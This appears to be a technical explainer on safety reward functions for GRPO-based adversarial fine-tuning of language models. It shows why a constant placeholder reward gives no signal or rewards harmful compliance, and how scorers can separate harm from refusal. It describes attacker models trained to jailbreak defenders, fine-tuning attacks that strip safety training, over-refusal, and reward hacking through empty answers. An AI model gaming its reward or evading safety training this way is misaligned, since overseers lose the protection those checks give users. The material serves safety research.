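# Safety reward functions for adversarial fine-tuning of language models, and why a constant placeholder reward fails

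## How a safety score enters adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a language model further on prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, so that the model learns to answer them safely. Developers do it because safety training that works on a plain request often fails when someone disguises it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, measured this difference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open chat model. On one test set, the model gave harmful answers to 2.7% of the plainly worded harmful prompts and 30.3% of the adversarial ones.

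In the reinforcement-learning version of adversarial fine-tuning, the model writes answers to an adversarial prompt. The safety scorer is a function that takes the prompt and an answer and returns a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Adversarial fine-tuning here means only training a model to resist attack. Attackers also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, and they can use the same algorithm. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm called GRPO to train models to resist attack, and it cites earlier work in which GRPO removed the safety training from a wide range of models with a single harmful prompt and a small number of steps. The earlier work rewarded harmful content, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues reward the defending model for withholding it.

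### One prompt, one training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Suppose the policy receives a request for a crime novel chapter in which a swindler emails a bank's customers for their passwords, with the email quoted in full. The policy samples several responses to this prompt, which differ because each is a separate random draw. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight responses, but this example uses four to show the arithmetic. The safety scorer scores each response together with the prompt, and the four scores serve as the rewards. The scores in this table are invented.

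| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the chapter with a complete, usable email | 0.1 | −1.13 |
| Writes the email and adds a warning | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| Declines | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| Writes the chapter without any usable email text | 0.9 | +1.13 |

The last column holds the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response scored than a baseline. In GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, the baseline is the average of the group:

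$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt. The four scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.354, so the best response gets (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.354, or 1.13. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need that network because it compares each response with the others to the same prompt.

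The advantages then enter a loss, which training makes as small as it can. In the form that Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use, it is, for one group,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Minimizing the loss makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping prevents any further gain once the ratio has moved more than $\epsilon$ from 1, which keeps each update small. After this step, the policy is slightly more likely to decline the novelist's request, or to write the chapter without the email, and slightly less likely to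 produce a working phishing message. A training run consists of thousands of these steps on thousands of prompts.

The formula uses only relative scores. Had the same four responses scored 0.51, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.59, their advantages would have been the same, because subtracting the mean cancels the level and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. A response can therefore get a positive advantage merely by being the least bad in a bad group, and Chen and colleagues point out that unsafe responses do get reinforced in this way. A response also gets a larger advantage when its score is rare in the group. If a yes-or-no scorer passes one response in eight, that response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38, so one wrong label on a lone response changes the policy a lot. Developers can turn off the division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's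 *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for GRPO in the open-source library TRL, explains that the division may bias training according to how hard a question is, but warns that without it the size of each update depends on the raw scale of the rewards.

Whatever formula is used, the update can only reweight responses that the policy has produced. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against adversarial rewrites of harmful requests, and the starting model refused none of the harder ones. GRPO raised the refusal rate to 48%, but refusals stayed erratic. A second stage of training was needed to make them more consistent by having the model imitate good refusals directly.

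The last term of the loss is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge; $\beta$ sets its weight. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, value it because it keeps the models' output human-readable. Chen and colleagues add an extra penalty on benign prompts only, to preserve ordinary behaviour while leaving the answers to harmful prompts free to change. In TRL, however, $\beta$ is 0.0 by default. Hugging Face justifies this with studies of reasoning training in which the penalty proved inessential. Those studies are weak support for dropping it in safety training, where a developer also wants to keep the model's other abilities.

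### What can produce the score

Three kinds of program commonly do the grading. A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Wen and colleagues use one called Qwen3Guard, and Liu and colleagues mainly use WildGuard. A reward model gives a response a numerical score after training on human or AI preferences, typically on pairs of answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues use an existing one, ArmoRM, to get separate scores for safety, utility and honesty. An LLM judge is a general language model that grades a response using written instructions or a rubric. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompt GPT-4.1 to score on a scale from 0 to 1, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses GPT-4o's grades for its training rewards and compares them with human grades.

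Some projects don't use a scale from 0 to 1. Wen and colleagues give a fixed bonus for a safe response and an equal penalty for an unsafe one. Under GRPO, this choice of values makes no difference as long as safety is the only reward, because normalization removes the rewards' offset and scale. Paulus and colleagues don't use a numerical score. Their judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because they consider language models poor at giving accurate scores and more reliable at choosing between alternatives.

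The easiest way for a model to satisfy almost any of these graders is to refuse, which is usually acceptable when the prompt is harmful. But a model that has learned to refuse whatever looks suspicious will also refuse someone who asks how to kill a stuck process on a computer. This fault is called over-refusal, and it is why most of these projects include harmless prompts in their training data. Wen and colleagues train on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 benign requests, and Liu and colleagues split their 26,000 prompts evenly between the two.

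### Where the adversarial prompts come from

The simpler set-up trains the policy on a fixed collection of adversarial prompts, gathered once from human testers or automated attack methods, until the policy's scores stop improving. Chen and colleagues do this with harmful and benign prompts from an existing data set. The set-up needs few resources and is repeatable, and two runs with different scorers are easy to compare because the prompts stay the same.

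Because real attackers change their methods, one approach trains an attacker model alongside the policy, which acts as the defender. In Wen and colleagues' procedure, the attacker rewrites a plain request as one deceptive prompt. The defender samples a group of responses to that prompt, the guard model grades each, and GRPO updates the defender while the attacker stays frozen. After a number of these steps, the attacker writes a group of rewrites of one request, the defender answers each, and the update goes to the attacker instead. An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first train their attacker on worked examples.

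Projects differ over whether the attacker and defender should be the same model. Liu and colleagues train a single model to play both roles. They use REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to GRPO that compares rewards across a whole batch instead of within a group of answers to one prompt. Paulus and colleagues use two separate models, arguing that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily an unsafe defender.

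Liu and colleagues also compared training against a fixed collection of attacks with training against the model's own evolving attacks. With the fixed collection, their 14-billion-parameter model soon looked nearly perfect on the training attacks. But it still gave harmful answers to 51.4% of adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, down from 74.2% before training. With evolving attacks, the same model's rate fell to 27.2%. The gap narrowed when both runs also included supervised training on ordinary conversation, to 50.5% with fixed attacks and 37.2% with evolving ones. Evolving attacks therefore seem worth using, although they added about 44 to 48% to training time in the runs without supervised training, and these results come from one research group with one way of generating attacks.

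In every set-up, the scorer defines what counts as "safe". The prompts determine which situations the policy is trained on, and a label may mark a prompt as harmful, but neither shows whether a particular answer is safe. The sampler produces both good and bad answers, and GRPO ranks them by external scores. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model, whatever that model's faults. The scorer can also determine the attacker's target. Wen and colleagues give the attacker the defender's reward with the sign reversed, plus a term for correct formatting, so the attacker is trained to provoke whatever the scorer counts as a failure. Paulus and colleagues reject this simple reversal because an attacker could then win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

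There is some direct evidence that the choice of guard model affects the result. When Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard without changing the rest of the method, the rate of harmful answers from their 7-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9% to 44.1%. The effect is modest, as one would expect when both guard models are competent. The score is the policy's only guidance unless a method adds another source. Chen and colleagues, for example, also train on written examples of safe answers, which show the policy what to aim for even where the scores do not help.

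### The placeholder

In code, the scorer is a small function with a fixed interface, and during development it often starts out like this:

```python
def safety_score(prompt: str, response: str) -> float:
    # TODO: call a real safety classifier
    return 1.0
```

A placeholder reward is a stub that returns the same number for every response until somebody writes the real scorer. Library documentation often includes similar stand-ins. The custom-reward example from OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, assigns 0 or 1 at random, with a comment to replace this with the user's own logic. One of Hugging Face's examples gives 1.0 to any completion that is not empty, which in practice means nearly all of them. The *Reward Function* page in the documentation for Swift, another library, registers a reward named "dummy" that gives 1.0 to any completion whose length exceeds 1,024. These examples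 are harmless as illustrations of an interface, and nobody offers them as measures of quality.

It makes sense for developers to write such a stub so they can test the rest of the pipeline before the real scorer is ready. The scorer tends to arrive late because a guard model needs GPU memory, a commercial judge needs an account and a budget, and someone has to decide what counts as unsafe before either is useful. With the stub in place, the pipeline can load prompts, sample responses, compute the loss, save checkpoints and write logs without errors. TRL requires only that a custom reward function return a list of floating-point numbers, one per completion. A list of identical values meets that requirement, but GRPO turns each of them into an advantage of zero.

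## What happens when the reward is a constant

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and a constant placeholder gives every response the same reward. If the placeholder is the only reward, a GRPO run uses computing time and leaves the policy unchanged. The effect differs for other training methods, some of which train the policy on its own harmful answers. The placeholder does the most damage when a developer adds it to a helpfulness reward, because GRPO can then favour the most harmful response in the group.

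### GRPO with equal rewards

Suppose that every response in a group receives the same reward, $c$. The group's mean is then also $c$, and subtracting it leaves zero for every response. The standard deviation is zero as well, and only the tiny constant in the denominator, here written $\delta$, prevents a division of zero by zero. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the result:

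$$A_i = \frac{c - c}{0 + \delta} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Some implementations instead set the advantage to zero whenever the standard deviation is zero, as Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) do in *ExTra*.

The policy gradient is the direction in which training moves the model's weights. Each response $y_i$ to the prompt $x$ contributes the direction that would make it more likely, multiplied by its advantage. When all the advantages are zero, so is the sum:

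$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = 0$$

The value of $c$ has dropped out, so a stub that returns 0 or 0.5 has the same effect as one that returns 1.

In an example adversarial prompt, someone claims to train bank staff and asks for a complete phone script for talking customers into reading out their security codes. The policy samples four responses. The table compares the scores a real safety scorer might give them (the numbers are invented) with the 1.0 that a stub returns for each.

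| Response | Real score | Advantage | Stub's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1.0 | +1.20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains how such calls work and how to spot them (safe partial help) | 0.8 | +0.69 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gives the explanation with several usable lines of script (partial leak) | 0.3 | −0.57 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Writes the complete script (full harmful compliance) | 0.0 | −1.33 | 1.0 | 0 |

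The real scores have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of about 0.396. Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ for the standard deviation, which with four responses makes each advantage about 13% smaller and leaves zero advantages at zero. Training on the real scores makes the two safe responses more likely and the two unsafe ones less likely, while training on the stub leaves all four as likely as before.

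When the reward is constant, the KL penalty is the only term in the loss that can still change the model, and only if the developer has switched it on. It has no effect while the policy is identical to the reference model. But suppose a developer trains with a real scorer for a thousand steps, and then the scorer's server fails and the error-handling code returns 1.0 for every response. The KL penalty now pulls the policy back towards the starting model, undoing some of the safety training. TRL's default of $\beta = 0$ turns this penalty off. Weight decay, an optimizer setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can also change the model without any reward.

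Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed the prediction in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained models from the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math family with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 with a fixed probability $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. When they set $\gamma$ to 0, every response received a reward of 0, so all the gradients were zero and the model did not change. They tested a constant of 0, but the algebra is the same for a constant of 1.

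Equal rewards also occur in ordinary training, whenever the responses to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect. In He and colleagues' mathematics runs, 28 to 45% of training batches produced no usable gradient even though the checker worked, and the usual loss and accuracy curves did not reveal the problem. With a stub that always returns 1.0, no batch produces a usable gradient, but the average reward is 1.0 from the first step, which a developer could easily mistake for success.

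Some variants of GRPO try to fix groups with equal rewards, but they need a working scorer. DAPO, as Hu and colleagues describe, keeps sampling until a group contains both successes and failures. A stub never produces such a group, so sampling continues until it reaches the developer's limit. He and colleagues propose adding made-up reward values to a tied group before computing its mean and standard deviation. For four responses that all score 1.0, in a batch where every group is tied, their formula adds the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean falls to 0.75, and each real response gets an advantage of about +0.85, including the complete phone script. If the stub returns 0, all four get about −0.85. This method is reasonable when a real checker has approved all four responses, but with a stub it makes the algorithm raise or lower the probability of everything the policy writes.

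More elaborate algorithms don't solve the problem either. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a path-finding puzzle so hard that it never found a correct answer, so every reward was 0. A variant of GRPO and three methods designed for rare successes all stayed at a success rate of zero. Two of the three estimate the value of each reasoning step. The third aims for at least one correct answer in several attempts. In a follow-up run on an easier puzzle with a weak KL penalty, it penalized failed answers so heavily that the model's responses degenerated into repeated characters.

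Mixing in easier puzzles, some of which the model could already solve, did work because the checker scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. A stub would give every answer the same score, so a developer can't fix the problem by choosing better prompts.

### The same stub in other training methods

GRPO ignores a constant because it subtracts the group's mean. Methods that skip this subtraction do change the policy.

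REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies each response's direction by its raw reward. With a constant reward the average update is still zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so one response can become more likely only if others become less likely, and the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own responses. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) uses this identity to show that subtracting a baseline from the reward does not bias the update.

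A constant nonzero reward produces no change on average, but individual updates still change the policy. For example, a toy policy might have only two responses, a refusal and a harmful answer, and refuse with probability 0.6. Its only parameter is the log-odds of refusing. With a reward of 1, a sampled refusal raises the log-odds by 0.4 times the learning rate, and a sampled harmful answer lowers them by 0.6 times the learning rate. These changes cancel on average because refusals are more common (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6). But each step uses only a few samples and makes whichever response came up more likely. Over many steps the policy changes at random, and nothing in the reward stops it from moving towards harmful answers. If the constant is 0 instead, there is no update, and if it is −1, each step makes the sampled response less likely.

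A baseline equal to the expected reward removes this noise, because every response then has an advantage of $c - c = 0$. Mishra and colleagues show that GRPO is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline, so its advantages are zero when the reward is constant within a group. REINFORCE++ takes its baseline from the whole batch, so its advantages are zero only if every reward in the batch is the same, and a batch usually mixes adversarial and harmless prompts. Suppose the stub gives 1.0 to every answer to an adversarial prompt, while a working helpfulness scorer gives answers to harmless prompts 0.6 on average. If the batch contains equal numbers of both, its mean reward is 0.8. Every answer to an adversarial prompt then gets a positive advantage, whether or not it is harmful, which brings back the noise of plain REINFORCE.

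PPO subtracts the prediction of its value network. Once that network has learned to predict $c$ everywhere, the advantages are zero. Until then, its errors can act as rewards. When the only reward comes at the end of a response, the one-step estimate of the advantage for each earlier token is

$$\delta_t = v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

where $v(s_t)$ is the predicted final reward after $t$ tokens. Suppose an untrained network predicts 0.5 for the prompt alone, 0.7 once the response begins with "Sure" and 0.4 once it begins with "Sorry". The policy then learns to prefer "Sure" (+0.2) to "Sorry" (−0.1), although both lead to a final reward of 1.0. The errors shrink as the network learns. If the implementation rescales the advantages in each batch to a fixed spread, though, even tiny errors can still produce updates of normal size.

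Best-of-$n$ sampling involves no training. The system generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. In the phone-script example, it returns the refusal when it uses the real scores. With a constant reward, all the scores tie, and the choice depends on the code. Python's `max` function returns the first of the tied items, and other programs choose at random. The user gets an ordinary response for $n$ times the compute, and the safety check has no effect.

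Filtering followed by supervised training is riskier. The developer samples many responses, keeps those that score above a threshold such as 0.5, and trains the policy to imitate them. With the real scores, the filter keeps the refusal and the safe partial help. If a stub returns 0 for everything, the filter keeps nothing, and the developer will probably notice. If it returns 1.0, the filter keeps all four responses, and the policy is trained to imitate the complete phone script. With a model as easily misled as the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Liu and colleagues tested, about three in ten of the kept examples would be harmful.

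The harm from a constant reward depends on where the responses come from. If they are sampled from the policy and each is used once, training is equivalent to REINFORCE with a reward of 1, and the gradient is noisy but zero on average. However, supervised training often makes several passes over a fixed data set, and the policy can then memorize particular harmful answers. If the responses come from a less cautious model, imitation steadily moves the policy towards that model's behaviour.

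Preference training uses pairs of responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. A developer can build the pairs by comparing safety scores. The four responses form six pairs, and the safer response has the higher real score in all six. With a stub, all six are ties. Code that drops ties leaves an empty data set, which is a visible failure. But a line such as `if score_a >= score_b` marks the first response in each tied pair as preferred. The refusal then wins all three of its pairs if the responses are in the order of the table, and the complete script wins all three of its pairs if the order is reversed.

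If the responses are in random order, the labels contradict each other and roughly cancel over a large data set. But if an earlier step sorted the responses by length, or always listed one model's answers first, the policy learns a consistent preference unrelated to safety.

### A constant inside a combined reward

Developers who worry about over-refusal rarely train on safety alone, so a stub often sits beside a working helpfulness score. It might seem neutral there, since it adds the same amount to every response. GRPO does remove the constant, but this leaves the helpfulness score in sole control. With a safety weight $w_s$, a helpfulness weight $w_h$ and helpfulness scores $h_i$, the reward is $r_i = w_s c + w_h h_i$, and the advantage becomes

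$$A_i = \frac{h_i - \operatorname{mean}(h)}{\operatorname{std}(h)}$$

for any positive $w_h$. Neither weight appears in the result. A developer who notices unsafe behaviour and raises the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.9 will therefore change nothing. If the developer has turned off the division by the standard deviation, the weights do affect the size of the update, but the order of the responses stays the same.

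On an adversarial prompt, the response that best satisfies the request is often the most harmful. The next table lists invented helpfulness scores for the same four responses, and the reward is the unweighted average of safety and helpfulness.

| Response | Real safety | Helpfulness | Advantage with constant safety | Advantage with real safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.52 | +0.17 |
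| Safe partial help | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.17 | +1.52 |
| Partial leak | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Full harmful compliance | 0.0 | 0.9 | +1.18 | −1.18 |

With a constant safety score of 1.0, the averaged rewards are 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. GRPO makes the complete phone script more likely and pushes hardest against the refusal. With the real safety scores, the rewards are 0.55, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45, and safe partial help clearly gets the highest reward. The code runs without errors in both cases.

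The stub therefore reverses the purpose of the training, because the prompts are designed to draw out harmful answers and the reward now favours giving them. This resembles the fine-tuning attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite. The strength of this effect in a real run would depend on the helpfulness scorer. One that gives harmful text lower scores would weaken the effect by partly replacing the safety scorer.

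Normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results, as some developers do, doesn't help. The constant contributes four zeros, which leave the helpfulness advantages unchanged.

When the developer multiplies the two scores, the value of the constant becomes important. Multiplying by 1 leaves the helpfulness scores unchanged, so the advantages are again −1.52, −0.17, +0.51 and +1.18. Multiplying by 0.5 halves every reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that. Multiplying by 0 makes every reward 0, which wipes out the helpfulness signal too and stops the training. With the real safety scores, the products are 0.10, 0.40, 0.21 and 0, and safe partial help again comes first, with an advantage of about +1.50. (The partial leak gets +0.22 and the refusal −0.52, so multiplication has problems of its own.)

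When the safety reward is multiplied by other reward terms, a placeholder that returns 0 is safer than one that returns 1, because it halts learning instead of rewarding compliance. When the terms are added, both values are equally bad. A placeholder that raises an error is better than either, because the run can't continue until somebody writes the scorer.

A safety score can also decide which responses qualify for a bonus. Hu and colleagues use correctness this way, giving correct answers a bonus for being unlike earlier ones and adding it after GRPO has normalized the main reward. If a developer copies this design but replaces correctness with a safety stub that returns 1.0, the main advantages are all zero and every response qualifies for the bonus. The novelty bonus is then the only reward left, so an unusual harmful answer receives a higher reward than a routine refusal.

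The same reasoning applies to any other reward in the sum. If the stub is added to a formatting bonus, GRPO trains only formatting, and if it is added to a length penalty, GRPO trains only brevity. A constant defender reward can also spoil the training of a co-trained attacker. In Wen and colleagues' attacker reward, only the formatting term would still vary, so the attacker would learn to write well-formatted prompts whether or not they work as attacks.

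### Why random rewards are different

Several experiments have found that a model can improve when its rewards are random, but these results do not extend to a constant reward. A coin flip and a constant both have a Youden's J, a measure of how well a scorer separates safe from unsafe responses, of 0, but only the coin flip varies within the group. If the four responses to the phone-script prompt happen to receive 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the policy becomes more likely both to refuse and to write the complete script.

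When each reward is a coin flip, all the rewards in a group of four match one time in eight, and those in a group of sixteen almost never do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that the advantages from such random rewards average zero. But in a group of sixteen, their typical size is about 0.97. Random rewards therefore produce large updates in arbitrary directions, while a constant reward produces no update.

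In the best-known result, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. True rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only selected wrong answers by 24.1. The effect depended heavily on the model. For most Llama and OLMo models, random rewards either did not help or lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it cannot run, may help explain its gain. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were spurious.

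Researchers disagree about how random rewards could strengthen such a habit. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits each change in a token's probability in proportion to its existing probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token, or piece of a word, with a probability of 0.85. With the usual limit of 20%, clipping would stop its rise only at 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A token at 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. Clipping therefore restricts uncertain choices more than confident ones, so random updates could gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

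Chen, Li and colleagues found evidence against this. In their runs with the same model, clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time. Accuracy often improved when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on.

Another explanation is contamination: the model may have seen the test problems during its original training. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test that Qwen's training data could not have included, Qwen's rate was zero. They then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Accurate rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis, that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored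 answers instead of reasoning.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question, lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore adaptation to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that if training improves reasoning, it should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

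Chen, Li and colleagues propose model strength as the explanation instead. Random rewards deprive correct responses of some of the advantage they should have received. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected loss is $n(G-n)/G$. For a group of sixteen, this is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are, so a strong model should lose less. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so this part of the argument works only for models that already get more than half right. As evidence, they report gains from random rewards in a strong Llama-based model. They also say that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorized answers as the cause of the gains.

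*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, suggests that both explanations are incomplete. It used synthetic arithmetic problems, so leaked answers are an unlikely cause. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. When trained on responses written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When trained on responses written by the later version, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. The quality of the responses and rewards can't explain the difference between the two versions, because both received the same ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates sometimes bring out an ability that a model already has but does not yet use.

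The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%.

These gains are unreliable. One run in the first experiment rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in its group of sixteen runs was 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, also reports code-generation experiments in which a checker with a J of 0 led to no learning.

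None of the explanations applies to a constant reward, because each needs advantages that differ from zero. Clipping limits the product of the probability ratio and the advantage, and that product is zero when the advantage is zero. Training can bring out a memorized answer or an unused ability only if some update raises its probability. The model-strength argument concerns advantages that chance has misdirected, and a constant reward produces no such advantages. Shao and colleagues obtained similar gains, at different speeds, when they rewarded each response with a probability of only 0.001. With sixteen responses per group, about 98.4% of groups would then contain only zero rewards, so the other 1.6% must have driven the change. The model did not change when the probability was exactly 0.

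Adding a little random noise to a constant reward so that the advantages are no longer zero would be a mistake. Rewards of 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 and 0.999 give advantages of about +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation however small it is. The noise therefore turns the constant reward into a random one. The gains from random rewards were on mathematics and similar tasks, where bringing out an existing ability improves the score. On an adversarial prompt, random updates could as easily strengthen an existing tendency to comply as one to refuse.

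## Deciding what the safety score measures

To replace the placeholder, someone has to decide which answers deserve a high score. Two prompts and three kinds of answer show most of the difficulty. In the first prompt, a café owner asks for a review falsely claiming that a rival café gave her food poisoning. In the second, a customer who did fall ill there asks for a review saying so.

| Prompt | Refuses | Helps safely | Helps harmfully |
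|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a false review of a rival | Declines: 1 | Offers to write an advertisement for her own café: 1 | Writes the false review: 0 |
| Benign: a true review | Declines: 1 for safety, though the customer gets nothing | Writes an honest review: 1 | Writes the review and adds the café owner's home address: 0 |

The refusal of the benign request is the difficult cell to score. Declining harms nobody, so a scorer that measures only harm must give it 1. The honest review also gets 1, and GRPO gets no training signal from a tie, so the policy would keep refusing. Lowering the refusal's score to 0 would instead tie it with publishing someone's home address. It is better to keep the refusal's safety score at 1 and penalize the refusal with a separate term.

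In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues instead have a judge grade answers to harmful prompts for harm and answers to benign prompts for helpfulness, so refusing a benign request earns 0. This corrects over-refusal but does not cover the last cell of the table, because the helpfulness scale doesn't lower the grade of a useful review that includes a home address.

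A scorer also needs the prompt as input. "I was ill the night after I ate here. Avoid the chicken" is an honest warning when written for the customer and a fabrication when written for the café owner. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to the café owner but useless to the customer. A function given only the response has to score each text the same for both prompts.

The scorer needs a separate rule for empty responses. If it checks only for harm, it gives an empty response a score of 1, and the policy can get the maximum reward by never finishing an answer. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave no final answer to more than a third of the prompts in one test set. Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the figure to 11.7% without any change in the model. In training, they give a missing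 answer a reward of 0.

### Three labels instead of one

A scorer makes predictable mistakes if it merges three separate questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. If it counts every answer to a harmful request as unsafe unless the model refused, it gives the offer of an advertisement a 0. If it counts every refusal as safe, it misses the harm in a response that begins "I can't write that" and then suggests which symptoms would sound convincing.

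Liu and colleagues get a yes-or-no label for each question from a guard model and build the defender's reward from two terms. The harm term is $+r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless response and $-r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmful one, whatever the prompt. The refusal term is $+r_{\text{refusal}}$ when the model refuses a harmful request or answers a benign one, and $-r_{\text{refusal}}$ otherwise. Wen and colleagues use the same two terms. In the next table, $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ are both 1 for illustration.

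| Request | Response | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal followed by harmful hints | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

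If the two terms are equal in size, a refusal that leaks harmful hints scores the same as a harmless answer to a harmful request. Likewise, a harmful answer to a benign request scores the same as a refusal. Making $r_{\text{harm}}$ the larger term gives the harmless response the higher score in both cases. With sizes of 2 and 1, the harmless answer to the harmful request gets +1 and the leaking refusal gets −1.

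The sizes of the two terms also matter for the theory. Wen and colleagues prove that a defender at the game's equilibrium always responds safely, but they define "safe" as a reward of at least zero. If the two terms were equal, a harmful answer to a benign request would count as safe. Making $r_{\text{harm}}$ larger gives every harmful response a negative total, so the definition matches the ordinary meaning of "safe".

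On a harmful request, though, a refusal always scores $2r_{\text{refusal}}$ more than a harmless answer. Both projects therefore train the policy to refuse the café owner instead of offering her a legitimate alternative. A response that refuses and then offers an alternative might avoid the penalty, depending on whether the guard model labels it a refusal.

The two projects label different versions of the request. Liu and colleagues label the prompt that the defender receives, after the attacker has rewritten it. If the disguise fools the guard model, the defender loses reward for refusing a harmful request. Wen and colleagues label the original request, which no disguise can affect. But an attacker may rewrite a harmful request so heavily that it becomes harmless, and the defender then loses reward for answering it. Liu and colleagues discourage such rewrites by rewarding the attacker when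 its rewrite keeps the original label. Wen and colleagues' attacker reward has no such term, so their attacker can gain reward by making the request harmless.

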